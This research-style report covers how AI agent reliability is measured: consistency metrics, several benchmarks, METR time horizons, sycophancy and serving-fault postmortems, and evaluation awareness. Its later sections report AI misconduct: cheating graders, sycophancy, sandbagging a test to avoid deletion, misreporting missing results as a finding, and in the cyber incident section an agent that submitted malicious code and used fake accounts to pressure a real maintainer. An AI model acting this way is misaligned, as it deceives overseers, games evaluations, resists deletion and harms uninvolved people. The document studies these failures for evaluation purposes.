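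One of the two objections the paper answers is that separate reliability tests are unnecessary because a capable enough agent will also be reliable. Rabanser and colleagues agree that an agent with perfect accuracy is perfectly consistent, but they reply that current agents are far from perfect and that harder benchmarks keep replacing the ones they master. The formula gives some support to both sides. If an agent's average accuracy is a, its outcome consistency can't be lower than (2a − 1)². This minimum is 0.96 at 99% accuracy and 0.64 at 90%. At 50% it is zero, so one agent can be completely inconsistent while another with the same accuracy is perfectly consistent.

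The other objection is that reliability isn't always desirable, because a brainstorming tool that produces the same ideas every time isn't very useful. They reply that developers can drop or reweight any metric that doesn't suit the job. This is sensible for a single product, but it weakens the case for ranking all agents by one overall score.

The experiment is therefore good evidence that better accuracy doesn't guarantee better consistency or discrimination, but much weaker evidence of how fast overall reliability is improving.

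### Everyday tasks with safety conditions

A much larger experiment found that stronger models gave more repeatable results. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 100 everyday tasks, such as arranging appointments and checking bills. The tasks are based on patterns in more than 10 million real requests to personal assistants. A typical task provides 188 files, some of them outdated or contradictory. To pass, the agent must meet every condition for correctness and safety.

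The November version of the paper covered 12 models and 53,100 attempts. The December version covers 19 models in five scaffolds, with three levels of reasoning effort and three attempts at each task, for a total of 84,600 attempts. Of these, 42.9% passed. At least one of the three attempts passed in 59.9% of cases, and all three passed in 26.5%.

The table shows some of the models. The fourth column is pass^3 divided by pass@1, which gives the chance that the other two attempts also passed when one did. The last column counts only attempts that met every correctness condition.

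| Model | pass@1 | pass^3 | Other two attempts also passed | Correct but broke a safety condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.5% | 48.8% | 78% | 6.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 61.9% | 47.0% | 76% | 6.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 58.8% | 46.7% | 79% | 4.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 47.0% | 29.4% | 63% | 14.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 37.9% | 18.5% | 49% | 12.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 21.1% | 7.5% | 36% | 20.7% |
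| GPT-6 Luna | 18.8% | 8.5% | 45% | 7.9% |

An agent with a higher pass rate is more likely to pass again, which explains part of the pattern in the fourth column. But GPT-6 Astra was also more consistent than the average agent. It had both passes and failures in only 26.3% of cases, compared with 33.4% for the average agent, even though its pass rate allowed about as much variation. Safety followed the pass rate less closely. GPT-6 Luna had the lowest pass rate of the 19 models, but when its work was correct, it broke safety conditions less often than Claude Opus 5.5 did.

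Across all models, 11.2% of the attempts that met every correctness condition broke a safety condition. A benchmark that checked only the result would have counted these as successes.

The choice of scaffold mattered too. For a typical model, the best and worst of the five scaffolds were 8.3 points apart. Among the five best models, the typical gap between scaffolds was 9.6 points, larger than the typical gap of 7.9 points between models. A reliability profile measured in one scaffold may therefore not hold in another.

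ShellBench's strict grading makes its pass rates hard to interpret. In one task, the agent had to choose a restaurant and write a note naming the files behind its decision. Agents chose the right restaurant in 828 of 846 attempts but passed only 220, and 518 attempts failed only because the note didn't name the right sources. Whether those 518 count as unreliable depends on whether the user needs the sources. A safety failure can also be an omission. In another task, the agent's plan didn't properly cover a child's school pickup in 646 of 846 attempts, but ShellBench doesn't rate how serious such failures would be.

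GPT-6.1 Sol, one of the tested models, graded 90 of the 100 tasks. Koc and colleagues compared 278 of its verdicts on individual conditions with human reviewers' verdicts, and 89.9% matched. The reviewers confirmed 81 of its 84 passes on safety conditions but only 10 of its 17 failures, so the true rate of safety failures may be lower than reported. Grader errors can also make an agent look inconsistent. If a grader wrongly failed 5% of good attempts at random, an agent that was right every time would have a pass^3 of only 86%.

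Koc and colleagues note that their records don't fully show how they handled retries and technical errors. Archived results reproduce the pass rates for 79 of the 94 combinations of model and scaffold.

### Easy questions that models sometimes miss

Agents on long tasks can fail for many reasons. In November 2026, Google DeepMind ran a simpler test of whether models could answer easy questions correctly every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 questions in 136 families of four. One question asks how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. According to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, each family has one original question and three variations with different wording, objects or layout.

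The team tested 18 models. The five best answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single attempt, but on average they passed 85.8% of question families. To pass a family, a model had to answer every question in it correctly on every repeated run. GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest, passing 92.4%. With 136 families, the 95% interval around that score is about ±4.5 points. The weakest of the 12 models in the paper's main chart passed 18.6% of families.

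The errors clustered in particular families. If a model answered each of a family's four questions four times, with an independent 97% chance of being right each time, it would get all 16 answers right in only 61% of families. The best models did much better than that, so they must have answered most families reliably and made repeated errors in a few. Across all the models, 73% of wrong answers involved visual perception, where extra reasoning helped much less than it did with text.

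These figures overstate how often models fail at easy questions in general, because the team selected for questions that models get wrong. An original question qualified only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. It also needed "Shock Value," meaning that a failure would look absurd for such a capable model. If each model has a 1% chance of failing a question on each try, the chance of at least one failure in the 20 tries is 18%. If each model has a 10% chance, the chance of at least one failure rises to 88%. The harder question is therefore almost five times as likely to get into the exam.

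The selection may also affect rankings, since the five models came from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. A question that one of them failed is likely to be harder for that model, and perhaps for its successors, than for other companies' models. But the team chose the questions in May and June, and some of the failures that led to their selection probably happened by chance and wouldn't recur. To estimate the failure rate on ordinary easy questions, a tester would need to draw questions at random from real use, without first checking whether models fail them.

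The exam still shows that a model with a high single-attempt score can repeatedly fail a noticeable number of questions, even ones that most people can answer. It can't measure how reliable agents are, because Kelly and colleagues deliberately gave the models single questions without tools or a scaffold, to test the model alone. An agent could do better, for example by zooming in on a picture, or worse, by acting on a misread sign.

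### How reliable an agent has to be

Whether 62% or 92% is good enough depends on who checks the work and how much harm an error would do. Rabanser and colleagues distinguish agents that assist a person from agents that act alone. A programmer can reject a bad suggestion from a coding assistant, so these tools became popular despite their errors. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when it works alone. Rabanser and colleagues recommend that organizations set minimum scores for consistency and safety before moving an agent from a trial to real use, but don't propose what those scores should be.

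A simple calculation gives a starting point. Suppose a person can check an agent's work for a cost h and catches every error, and an error that nobody catches costs L. If the agent succeeds with probability p, unchecked errors cost an average of (1 − p)L per task. Skipping the check saves money only if that is less than h, so the agent needs

p > 1 − h/L

The table shows the result when a check costs $2. The last column gives the number of independent attempts the agent must complete without failure for a tester to be 95% confident that it meets the requirement.

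| Cost of an uncaught error | Success rate needed | Failure-free attempts needed |
|---|---|---|
| $5 | 60% | 6 |
| $50 | 96% | 74 |
| $2,000 | 99.9% | About 3,000 |
| $200,000 | 99.999% | About 300,000 |

In practice, some of an agent's errors will cost more than others, so a company would do this calculation for each serious type. A refund agent might need only 96% success at choosing the right amount but 99.9% at checking the customer's identity.

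An agent with good discrimination can take over part of the work even if its average success rate is too low. Suppose an agent handles 100 requests, gets 90 right, and is confident about 80 of the 100. If 79 of those 80 are right, its success rate on them is almost 99%, which is enough when an error costs $50. Staff can then check only the other 20.

The last column of the table shows why ordinary benchmarks can't establish very high reliability. Five runs of 26 tasks make 130 attempts. Even if the attempts were fully independent and none included a severe violation, the true rate of severe violations could still be as high as 2.3%. Aviation aims for less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, which nobody could verify through test flights alone.

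For expensive errors, it is therefore often easier to lower L than to raise p. A company can cap the refunds that an agent may issue, require a person to confirm deletions, or keep backups so that staff can undo a mistake. These safeguards protect customers even when the agent fails in a way that no test covered. The team should still test the safeguards, since a backup that doesn't restore properly leaves L as high as before.

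## How long a task an agent can complete

An agent's success rate also depends on how long the task is. An agent that nearly always fixes a one-line bug may fail at most projects that would take a programmer a week. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed measuring agents by their 50% time horizon, which is the time people with relevant expertise typically need for tasks that the agent has a 50% chance of completing.

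The hours describe the difficulty of the task, not how long the agent runs. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

### From human hours to one number

METR, the evaluation organization where Kwa works, first measures how long people take to complete the tasks. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity with about five years' experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents and work as fast as they can. METR discards failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of one hour and four hours give two hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports about four attempts per task. For 29% of the 228 tasks, METR had no usable human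 times and relied on an expert's estimate.

METR next picks a scaffold for the agent using a small set of practice tasks, then runs the agent six times on each task in the main set. A program scores the results. Agents sometimes cheat the scoring program, so METR searches the trajectories for signs of cheating, and several people review the suspicious runs before anyone changes a score. The process takes at least one to two weeks.

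METR then fits a curve that predicts the agent's probability of success p on a task that takes people a time t:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success. A higher α means a more capable agent, and β sets how quickly the odds fall as tasks get longer. Because the formula uses the logarithm of t, going from one hour to two lowers the odds by the same factor as going from ten to twenty. The fit gives a task less weight if it belongs to a large family of similar tasks.

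The horizon is the length at which the curve crosses the chosen success rate. The log-odds are 0 at 50% and 1.386 at 80%, so

50% horizon = 2^(α/β)

80% horizon = 2^((α − 1.386)/β)

In February 2026, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% chance of completing a 14.5-hour task and an 80% chance of completing a task of about one hour. Those lengths are 3.86 doublings apart, so β is about 0.36, meaning that each doubling of task length cut the model's odds of success by about 30%.

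### When the tasks run out

A time horizon has no maximum, unlike an ordinary benchmark score, so testers can add longer tasks and keep reporting results in the same units. This let METR plot models from 2019 to 2025 on one chart and find that the horizon doubled about every seven months.

The method still needs tasks that the agent fails. If an agent passes most of the longest tasks, the data don't show where its success rate drops to 50%, so that point has to be extrapolated. In a January 2026 note for METR, Kwa stressed how imprecise the result can be. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR gets these intervals by resampling its tasks, and a sample with few of the hardest ones produces a very long horizon.

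Later that month METR enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. The upper limit of the interval for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. The interval was wider again for the next model, Opus 4.6. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, gives an estimate of about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Of the 19 software tasks that would take people more than eight hours, the model solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably.

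With so few informative tasks, small decisions in the analysis can noticeably change the estimates. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 had dropped from 14.5 hours because METR corrected a mistake in regularization, which keeps a fitted curve from following the data too closely. The correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and affected older ones less, according to a March note for METR. In May METR added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In June it ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved before. METR concluded that these tasks couldn't establish an upper limit on what Mythos 5 could do.

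### The November 2026 update

METR replaced that chart on November 20, 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested models on open-ended work and on new tasks that take people far longer than the old ones. On the new tasks with checkable answers, public models had horizons of up to 27 hours, more than three working days. Horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

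The exact rate depends on which models and tasks are included in the trend. The best horizon was about one hour in March 2025, and reaching 27 hours from there in 20 months takes 4.8 doublings, or one every 4.2 months. Either rate is much faster than the original rate of one doubling every seven months.

Models also usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimization. This creates a problem for the method, because METR can time a task properly only if it finds people who complete it.

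An outside analysis nine days later suggests that the rate of growth is on firmer ground than the number of hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, dropped METR's assumption that the human times are exactly known:

| Change to the analysis | Effect on horizons |
|---|---|
| Include the uncertainty in human times | Intervals 14% wider |
| Take failed human attempts into account | Horizons 28% to 47% longer |
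| Assume a systematic error as large as the spread between people | Horizons up to 2.3 times longer or shorter |

The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. If every human time is too high by the same factor, every model's horizon is too long by that factor, but the growth rate from one model to the next stays the same.

An error that changes with task length would affect the estimated growth rate. For example, if METR's strongest contractors worked on the hardest tasks, those tasks would look shorter than if average contractors had done them. The newest models' measured horizons would then be too short, and progress would look too slow. ErnestScribbler couldn't check for this without more data and asked METR to provide it.

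Models did worse on the open-ended tasks, which require the kind of judgment that AI research needs. In one, models had to design new evaluations, and METR's researchers considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an article in MIT Technology Review. In another, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. METR had seen a related weakness in June, when Mythos 5 chose poor measures of success in an open-ended research task and prioritized the wrong information.

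One likely reason for the gap is that reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer. It is harder to apply to choices such as which research direction to pursue, where success may take months to confirm. Sayash Kapoor, who helped develop the reliability metrics in the previous section, told MIT Technology Review that he wasn't surprised by the result and welcomed the new kind of test.

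Kinniment and colleagues found that models were improving on tasks that are hard to score. The count of useful evaluation designs can't show such improvement, because it stays at zero until a model produces a design good enough to use. A graded score would be more informative, but it would depend on the judgment of a few researchers.

### Long tasks and reliable ones

An agent with a 50% horizon of 27 hours fails half the time on tasks of that length, so few people would delegate such a task to it. How much shorter a task must be for the agent to be dependable depends on how failures arise.

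In the simplest model, the agent has the same risk of a fatal mistake in every hour of work, however much it has already done. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) examines this idea, which treats an agent's success like a radioactive substance. If half of the attempts survive a task of length T, a quarter survive one of length 2T:

probability of success = (1/2)^(t/T)

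Setting this to 80% gives t = T × ln(1/0.8)/ln 2, or 0.32T, so the 80% horizon should be just under a third of the 50% horizon. The table compares this prediction with METR's measurements. The figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet come from *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), and those for GPT-5 from tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*:

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon, constant risk | 80% horizon, measured |
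|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55 minutes | 18 minutes | 20 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 44 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 14.5 hours | 4.7 hours | About 1 hour |

Constant risk fits the oldest model well and the newest badly. Opus 4.6 did far worse on short tasks than its 50% horizon would suggest. The curve through its two measured points also falls more slowly at the long end:

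| Length of task | Success on METR's curve | Success with constant risk |
|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 94% | 99.7% |
| 15 minutes | 89% | 99% |
| 1 hour | 80% | 95% |
| 4.7 hours | 64% | 80% |
| 14.5 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 58 hours | 33% | 6% |

A likely explanation is that tasks of the same length differ greatly in difficulty for an agent. METR found that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An agent that could never do a fifth of the tasks at every length would have little or no 80% horizon, even if it completed most of the other tasks, including ones many hours long.

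Mistakes that lead to further mistakes would instead make the risk of failure rise during a task, and the 80% horizon would be more than a third of the 50% horizon. *The Ineliminable Anchor* cites experiments in which earlier errors made later ones more likely, but mainly in models that don't reason before each step. In the two newer models in the table, differences between tasks must outweigh any such effect.

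So a company won't necessarily make an agent dependable by dividing a long job into one-hour pieces, because some of the pieces may be of a kind the agent can't do. As with refund agent A, finding out which kinds of task it fails at is more useful than setting a maximum task length.

The gap between the two horizons seems to be widening. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon grew about 16-fold and the 80% horizon only threefold. But METR says the two trends are very similar, and three models measured on two versions of the task set are too few to refute that. At least part of the widening may also be noise in the individual curves. METR's usual method fits a separate β for each model, which lets the ratio between the horizons vary. Nguyen and Fithian tested a version with one β, and so one ratio, for all models, and it predicted results left out of the fit better on all but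 one of 12 measures.

Users often want a success rate well above 80%. If Opus 4.6 had a constant risk of failure per minute of a task, its 99% horizon would be about 13 minutes. Extending METR's curve to 99% would give seven seconds. Both numbers are extrapolations. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because they would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could change the result.

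### Criticisms and METR's replies

METR rejects the view, held by many people, that its chart is a sign AI will soon replace a large share of office workers, and Transformer's *Against the METR graph* also disputes it. The chart's tasks are self-contained and come with clear instructions and a program that checks the result, while most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can score. Kwa and colleagues found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and later METR research found that agents scored substantially lower when graders judged their work as a whole instead of running tests.

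The human times also come from people new to the code, whom METR compares to a new hire or a freelancer. An employee who knows the project might finish a "two-hour" task much faster, so the horizon overstates how much of that employee's work the agent could take over.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that horizons on real work inside OpenAI and Google are far shorter than METR's chart implies, by a factor of 133 in OpenAI's case. This comparison exaggerates the conflict with METR's measurements because it uses a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success, extrapolated from other benchmarks. In METR's own update, the longest horizon at 50% success is about that length.

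The horizon can also understate what agents can do on tidy tasks. In April 2026 METR reported early results from MirrorCode, a benchmark on which agents completed coding tasks that would take people weeks, including rebuilding a 16,000-line program. Cotra estimated in March that agents already had horizons above 100 hours on software tasks with extremely precise specifications. Two tasks that take people the same time can therefore differ greatly in difficulty for agents, depending on how much the instructions leave open.

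Critics also point out that the tasks are mostly software tasks. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* notes that some simple spatial reasoning problems take people seconds and still defeat models, while models quickly do other things that would take people an extremely long time. METR accepts that a horizon applies only to tasks like those used to measure it. When it estimated horizons on nine benchmarks in areas such as science, robotics and self-driving, it found broadly similar growth rates but very different horizons. It expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. The similar growth rates support the claim that AI is improving quickly in many fields, but no one can use them to convert a software horizon into one for accounting or law.

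Nguyen and Fithian question whether equal steps on the scale are equal steps in ability. They refitted the results of 26 models and estimated from the data how difficulty rises with the time a task takes a human. Difficulty rose fairly steadily over most of the scale but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. A model whose horizon goes from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon goes from 30 minutes to five hours, although both increases are tenfold. GPT-4's horizon was about four minutes, so some of the rapid growth in the years after its release may have come from models passing through the range where difficulty hardly rises. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential trend, and the horizons of today's best models are far above 30 minutes.

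Timing people is expensive, and each new benchmark needs its own study. *BRIDGE* (2026) proposes predicting human times from how well models do on a task. This would make the scale cheaper to extend, but the predicted times would be weaker evidence about AI progress because they would come partly from the models the scale is meant to measure.

A more basic problem is that time horizons may become less meaningful as tasks get longer, because a month-long project usually divides into parts that several people can do at once. Debugging a failing test can't be split up this way, since each step depends on the last. METR already counts 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, not as a 1,000-hour task. Cotra suspects that many months-long software projects are closer to collections of short tasks than they look. If so, an agent that could reliably do 80-hour tasks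 might keep making progress on projects of any size, and a horizon of 500 hours would mean little more than one of 100. Cotra doubts that dividing projects this way would fully work, since dividing up a six-month project well enough might itself take two months. A colleague has suggested measuring difficulty by how long a large team would need.

### Neighboring checkpoints

On METR's trend, models released a year apart differ by a factor of ten in the length of task they can complete, so checkpoints saved a week apart would differ by about 5%. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, or roughly 13 months of progress on that trend.

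The checkpoints at 63% and 65% show the difficulty. The second has 9% higher odds of success. If the new data raised the odds on every task by that much, an agent with Opus 4.6's slope would have an 18% longer horizon, about 14 hours instead of 12. Correcting METR's regularization mistake changed that model's horizon by nearly as much.

A paired comparison of two checkpoints would be more precise than the published interval suggests. A team could resample the tasks, refit both curves each time and calculate an interval for the ratio of the horizons. But if the curves have the same slope, the checkpoint with the longer horizon is the one with the higher fitted odds of success on every task. The team can test for that directly by comparing the paired results, which doesn't require human times.

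METR's assessments of new models have relied on such direct comparisons. It compared Mythos 5 with an early checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview on the 38 hard tasks, and Mythos 5 generally did better. In its November summary on Claude Mythos 5.2, METR called the model a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. METR based that conclusion mainly on one task, a budget version of a contest to train a small language model quickly, and on information from Anthropic.

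The time horizon is therefore suited to comparing generations of models, and only while the test contains enough tasks that the newest generation fails. A training team can still sort tasks by how long they take humans. If a new checkpoint does better on day-long tasks and worse on ten-minute ones, its 50% horizon may rise while its 80% horizon falls, and the overall score could stay the same. Breaking the paired results down by task length would reveal the decline on short tasks.

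## Whether test results hold in real use

Even a day-long benchmark task is tidier than most real work. A team can run such a test correctly and still mispredict users' experience, if only because users bring a different mix of tasks.

An agent's success rate depends on the mix of requests it receives. Refund agent A scored 60% because it can handle only six of the ten kinds of request in its test. If those six kinds make up 90% of a company's real requests, the agent will get 90% right. If a delivery problem raises the other four kinds to 70% of requests, it will get 30% right. A team that has counted its real requests of each kind can correct for this by weighting the test results to match, but only for kinds of request that the test includes.

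Other differences are harder to correct. Someone often has to judge whether real work succeeded. The company may run the released model on different hardware and software from what it used for testing. The model may also behave differently when a task looks like a test.

### Work that people have to judge

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026), Epoch AI tried to narrow the gap between test results and real use by testing six models on tasks from its own work. It graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of employees. No model met that standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks.

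According to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, an October round of such a test with earlier models had 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centers, and research design. Each model got a workspace, a Google account, and about as much background as a new employee would. It had one attempt at each task, with no human help.

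The score is the share of items on a grading list that the work satisfies, and 100% means that Epoch AI could hand the task over to the model. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led in October, both averaging 65%. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, warn against reading this as 65% of the way to automation, because the items the models satisfied may have been the easier ones. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit for the models it was testing so low that 22% of runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about those models' abilities, an error that would force an employer to reject the report however well the rest of it read.

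The November models had similar weaknesses in research. They reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to pick out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, so Epoch AI could not have relied on them to grade these tasks. Two Claude models did better on a narrower job, matching a contractor at analyzing a data center.

The 17-point gap is uncertain. If the comparison covered 11 tasks, as in October, and the differences between the two models' scores had a standard deviation of 20 points across tasks, the 95% interval for the gap would run from about 4 to 30 points. With a standard deviation of 30 points, the interval would include zero. The finding that no model met the standard is affected by which tasks were included. Epoch AI removed a basic chart-making task before publishing the October results because Fable 5.1 usually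 did it acceptably on the first try, so the remaining scores understate how well models can do the whole job.

Another set of work tasks ranks the same two models in the opposite order. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, written for the consultancy SemiAnalysis, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) used 206 tasks from 11 fields where they expect the best models to be most valuable, such as chip design, finance and law. GPT-6.2 Astra came first, although they call it bad at software engineering. The two results are compatible because one model can be better than another at legal work but worse at designing a research project.

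A combined index hides such differences. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives the previous versions of these models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, overall scores of 166 and 164. On software engineering alone, Fable 5.1 leads, 167 to 164. A company choosing a model for one job should give little weight to a tie on the index.

Results also depend on how success is defined. In the Remote Labor Index, human evaluators judge whether an AI's work on freelance projects is at least as good as a paid professional's, and they give no partial credit. Fable 5 succeeded on 15.8% of projects, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The best agent at the benchmark's release succeeded on 2.5%. Some of the increase may come from the stronger scaffolds that the newer models used.

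### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI explained what went wrong in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published that May.

Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran its standard evaluations of skills such as mathematics and coding, checked for safety problems, asked experienced staff to talk to the model, and gave the new version to a small share of users. The evaluations looked good, and the users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of the staff said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy that could have confirmed this. It released the update because the evaluation and user results were good.

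Among other changes, the update added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. The trial with users was poorly suited to catching the problem because people may well approve of an answer that flatters them, and a larger trial would only have measured their approval more precisely.

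OpenAI finished the rollout on a Friday and by Sunday had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the system prompt that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy to its release tests, give more weight to its testers' judgment, and block releases over behavioral problems even when no metric showed them. It also planned an optional early-testing phase for users willing to give feedback.

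### Three faults in serving Claude

Answers can also get worse without any change to the model. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published in September 2025, describes three separate faults that made some of Claude's answers worse in August and early September. The faults were in Anthropic's serving system, the machines and software that answer users' requests.

| Fault | Began | Effect | Main correction |
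|---|---|---|---|
| The system sent some requests to servers set up for much longer inputs | August 5 | Worse answers to 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests at first, and to 16% in the worst hour | September 4 |
| Some servers had a wrong setting | August 25 | Stray Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, and errors in code | September 2 |
| New code exposed a fault in the software that prepares programs for the chips | August 25 | Mistakes in finding the most probable next tokens | From September 4 |

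Anthropic relied on benchmarks, safety tests, speed measurements, spot checks and trials on small groups of servers. Its benchmarks didn't show the decline users described, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The first fault, which misrouted 0.8% of requests, was probably also too small to detect. Even if every misrouted request had failed, a benchmark score would have dropped by less than a point, and the standard error with 500 tasks is about two points.

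The same fault was much more visible to people who used Claude all day. If each of 50 requests in a session were routed independently, the chance of at least one going to the wrong server would be 33%. But the system tended to send a user's later requests to the same server, so some people got many bad answers in a row and others got none. Anthropic estimates that about 30% of the people using its coding agent in that period had at least one message misrouted.

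Users complained of different symptoms because the faults overlapped and affected different machines. Complaints rose sharply on August 29, when a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across servers greatly increased the number of misrouted requests, but the company didn't at first connect the two. Anthropic's privacy rules, which restrict engineers' access to users' conversations, also made the faults harder to reproduce.

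Anthropic corrected the routing, restored earlier software, and replaced an approximate method of finding the most probable tokens with an exact one. It also said it would develop more sensitive evaluations, run them continuously on the systems that serve users, and build better tools for investigating complaints. Testing the serving systems matters because a sound result on one set of machines may not hold on another, just as coding benchmark results can change with memory limits.

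### Models that suspect a test

A model may recognize that it is probably being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. It may then follow rules it would otherwise break, or hide an ability. Better tests of the serving system can't solve this problem, because it comes from the model. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, argues that evaluation awareness undermines the evidence from evaluations, and that more capable models will probably be better at concealing it.

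Testers can measure evaluation awareness by searching a model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested. Hobbhahn's 2025 talk, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, gave rates of 1% to 2% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% for experimental models trained with reinforcement learning. Some models looked for files with names like "grader.py" and reasoned about what the grader would reward.

Another method is to ask the model whether an interaction comes from a test, which can give a very different answer from reading its reasoning. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, cites results for Claude Opus 4.6, which correctly identified tests 80% of the time but disclosed that it was aware of being tested in only 2.3% of interactions. The figures for its predecessor were 72% and 11%. A team that only read the models' reasoning would therefore have wrongly concluded that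 recognition had fallen. However, the 80% is hard to interpret without knowing how often the model mistook real conversations for tests, because a model that called everything a test would score 100%.

Neither method shows whether recognizing a test changes what the model does. To find out, researchers have to change whether the model believes it is being tested and compare its behavior. Hobbhahn reports that covert harmful behavior increased when researchers removed the model's awareness of the test and decreased when they added it. This is stronger evidence than a correlation between awareness and behavior, because tasks that look artificial may differ from other tasks in many ways.

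The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 96% of episodes in one test, the model considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). The figure doesn't show that the model was convinced it was being evaluated, or that it behaved any differently as a result.

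When a model suspects a test in 96% of episodes, it is almost impossible to usefully compare those episodes with the ones in which it didn't. A test of 500 episodes would include only 20 without suspicion. If the model broke no rules in those 20, its true rate of violations in such episodes could still be as high as 14%. The 20 would also be unrepresentative, since something about them kept the model from suspecting a test.

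What matters for reliability is how often the model suspects a test in real use. Suppose a model breaks a rule in 1% of episodes when it suspects a test and in 10% when it doesn't. A test in which it is suspicious 96% of the time would measure a violation rate of 1.4%. Its rate in use could be about the same or seven times higher:

| Real episodes in which the model suspects a test | Violations in real use |
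|---|---|
| 96% | 1.4% |
| 50% | 5.5% |
| 5% | 9.6% |

Repeating the tests any number of times would not show which row applies. The problem is probably worst for safety scores, because a model that expects to be observed has an obvious reason to behave well. A model has less reason to fix an ordinary bug differently in a test, so success rates and consistency on such tasks should carry over better to real use. But IAPS describes one exception, in which a model worked out all the right answers and then deliberately submitted a failing score to avoid deletion.

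### Mistaking real people for a simulation

Models can also make the opposite mistake. In July 2026 UK AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity challenge to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The testers had switched off its cyber safeguards and deliberately allowed internet access. In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. It caused no real-world harm, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026).

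Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organizations in nine of 43 runs, or 21% (95% interval 11% to 35%). This rate applies to this setup and isn't an estimate for ordinary use, where the safeguards would normally be on.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the challenge in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers gave similar results, though the problem was most prominent in Mythos 5.

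Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behavior in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. A model that can mistake real people for simulated ones may act on the same mistake in real use. Good behavior deserves less weight when the model suspects it is being tested, because the suspicion may have caused it.

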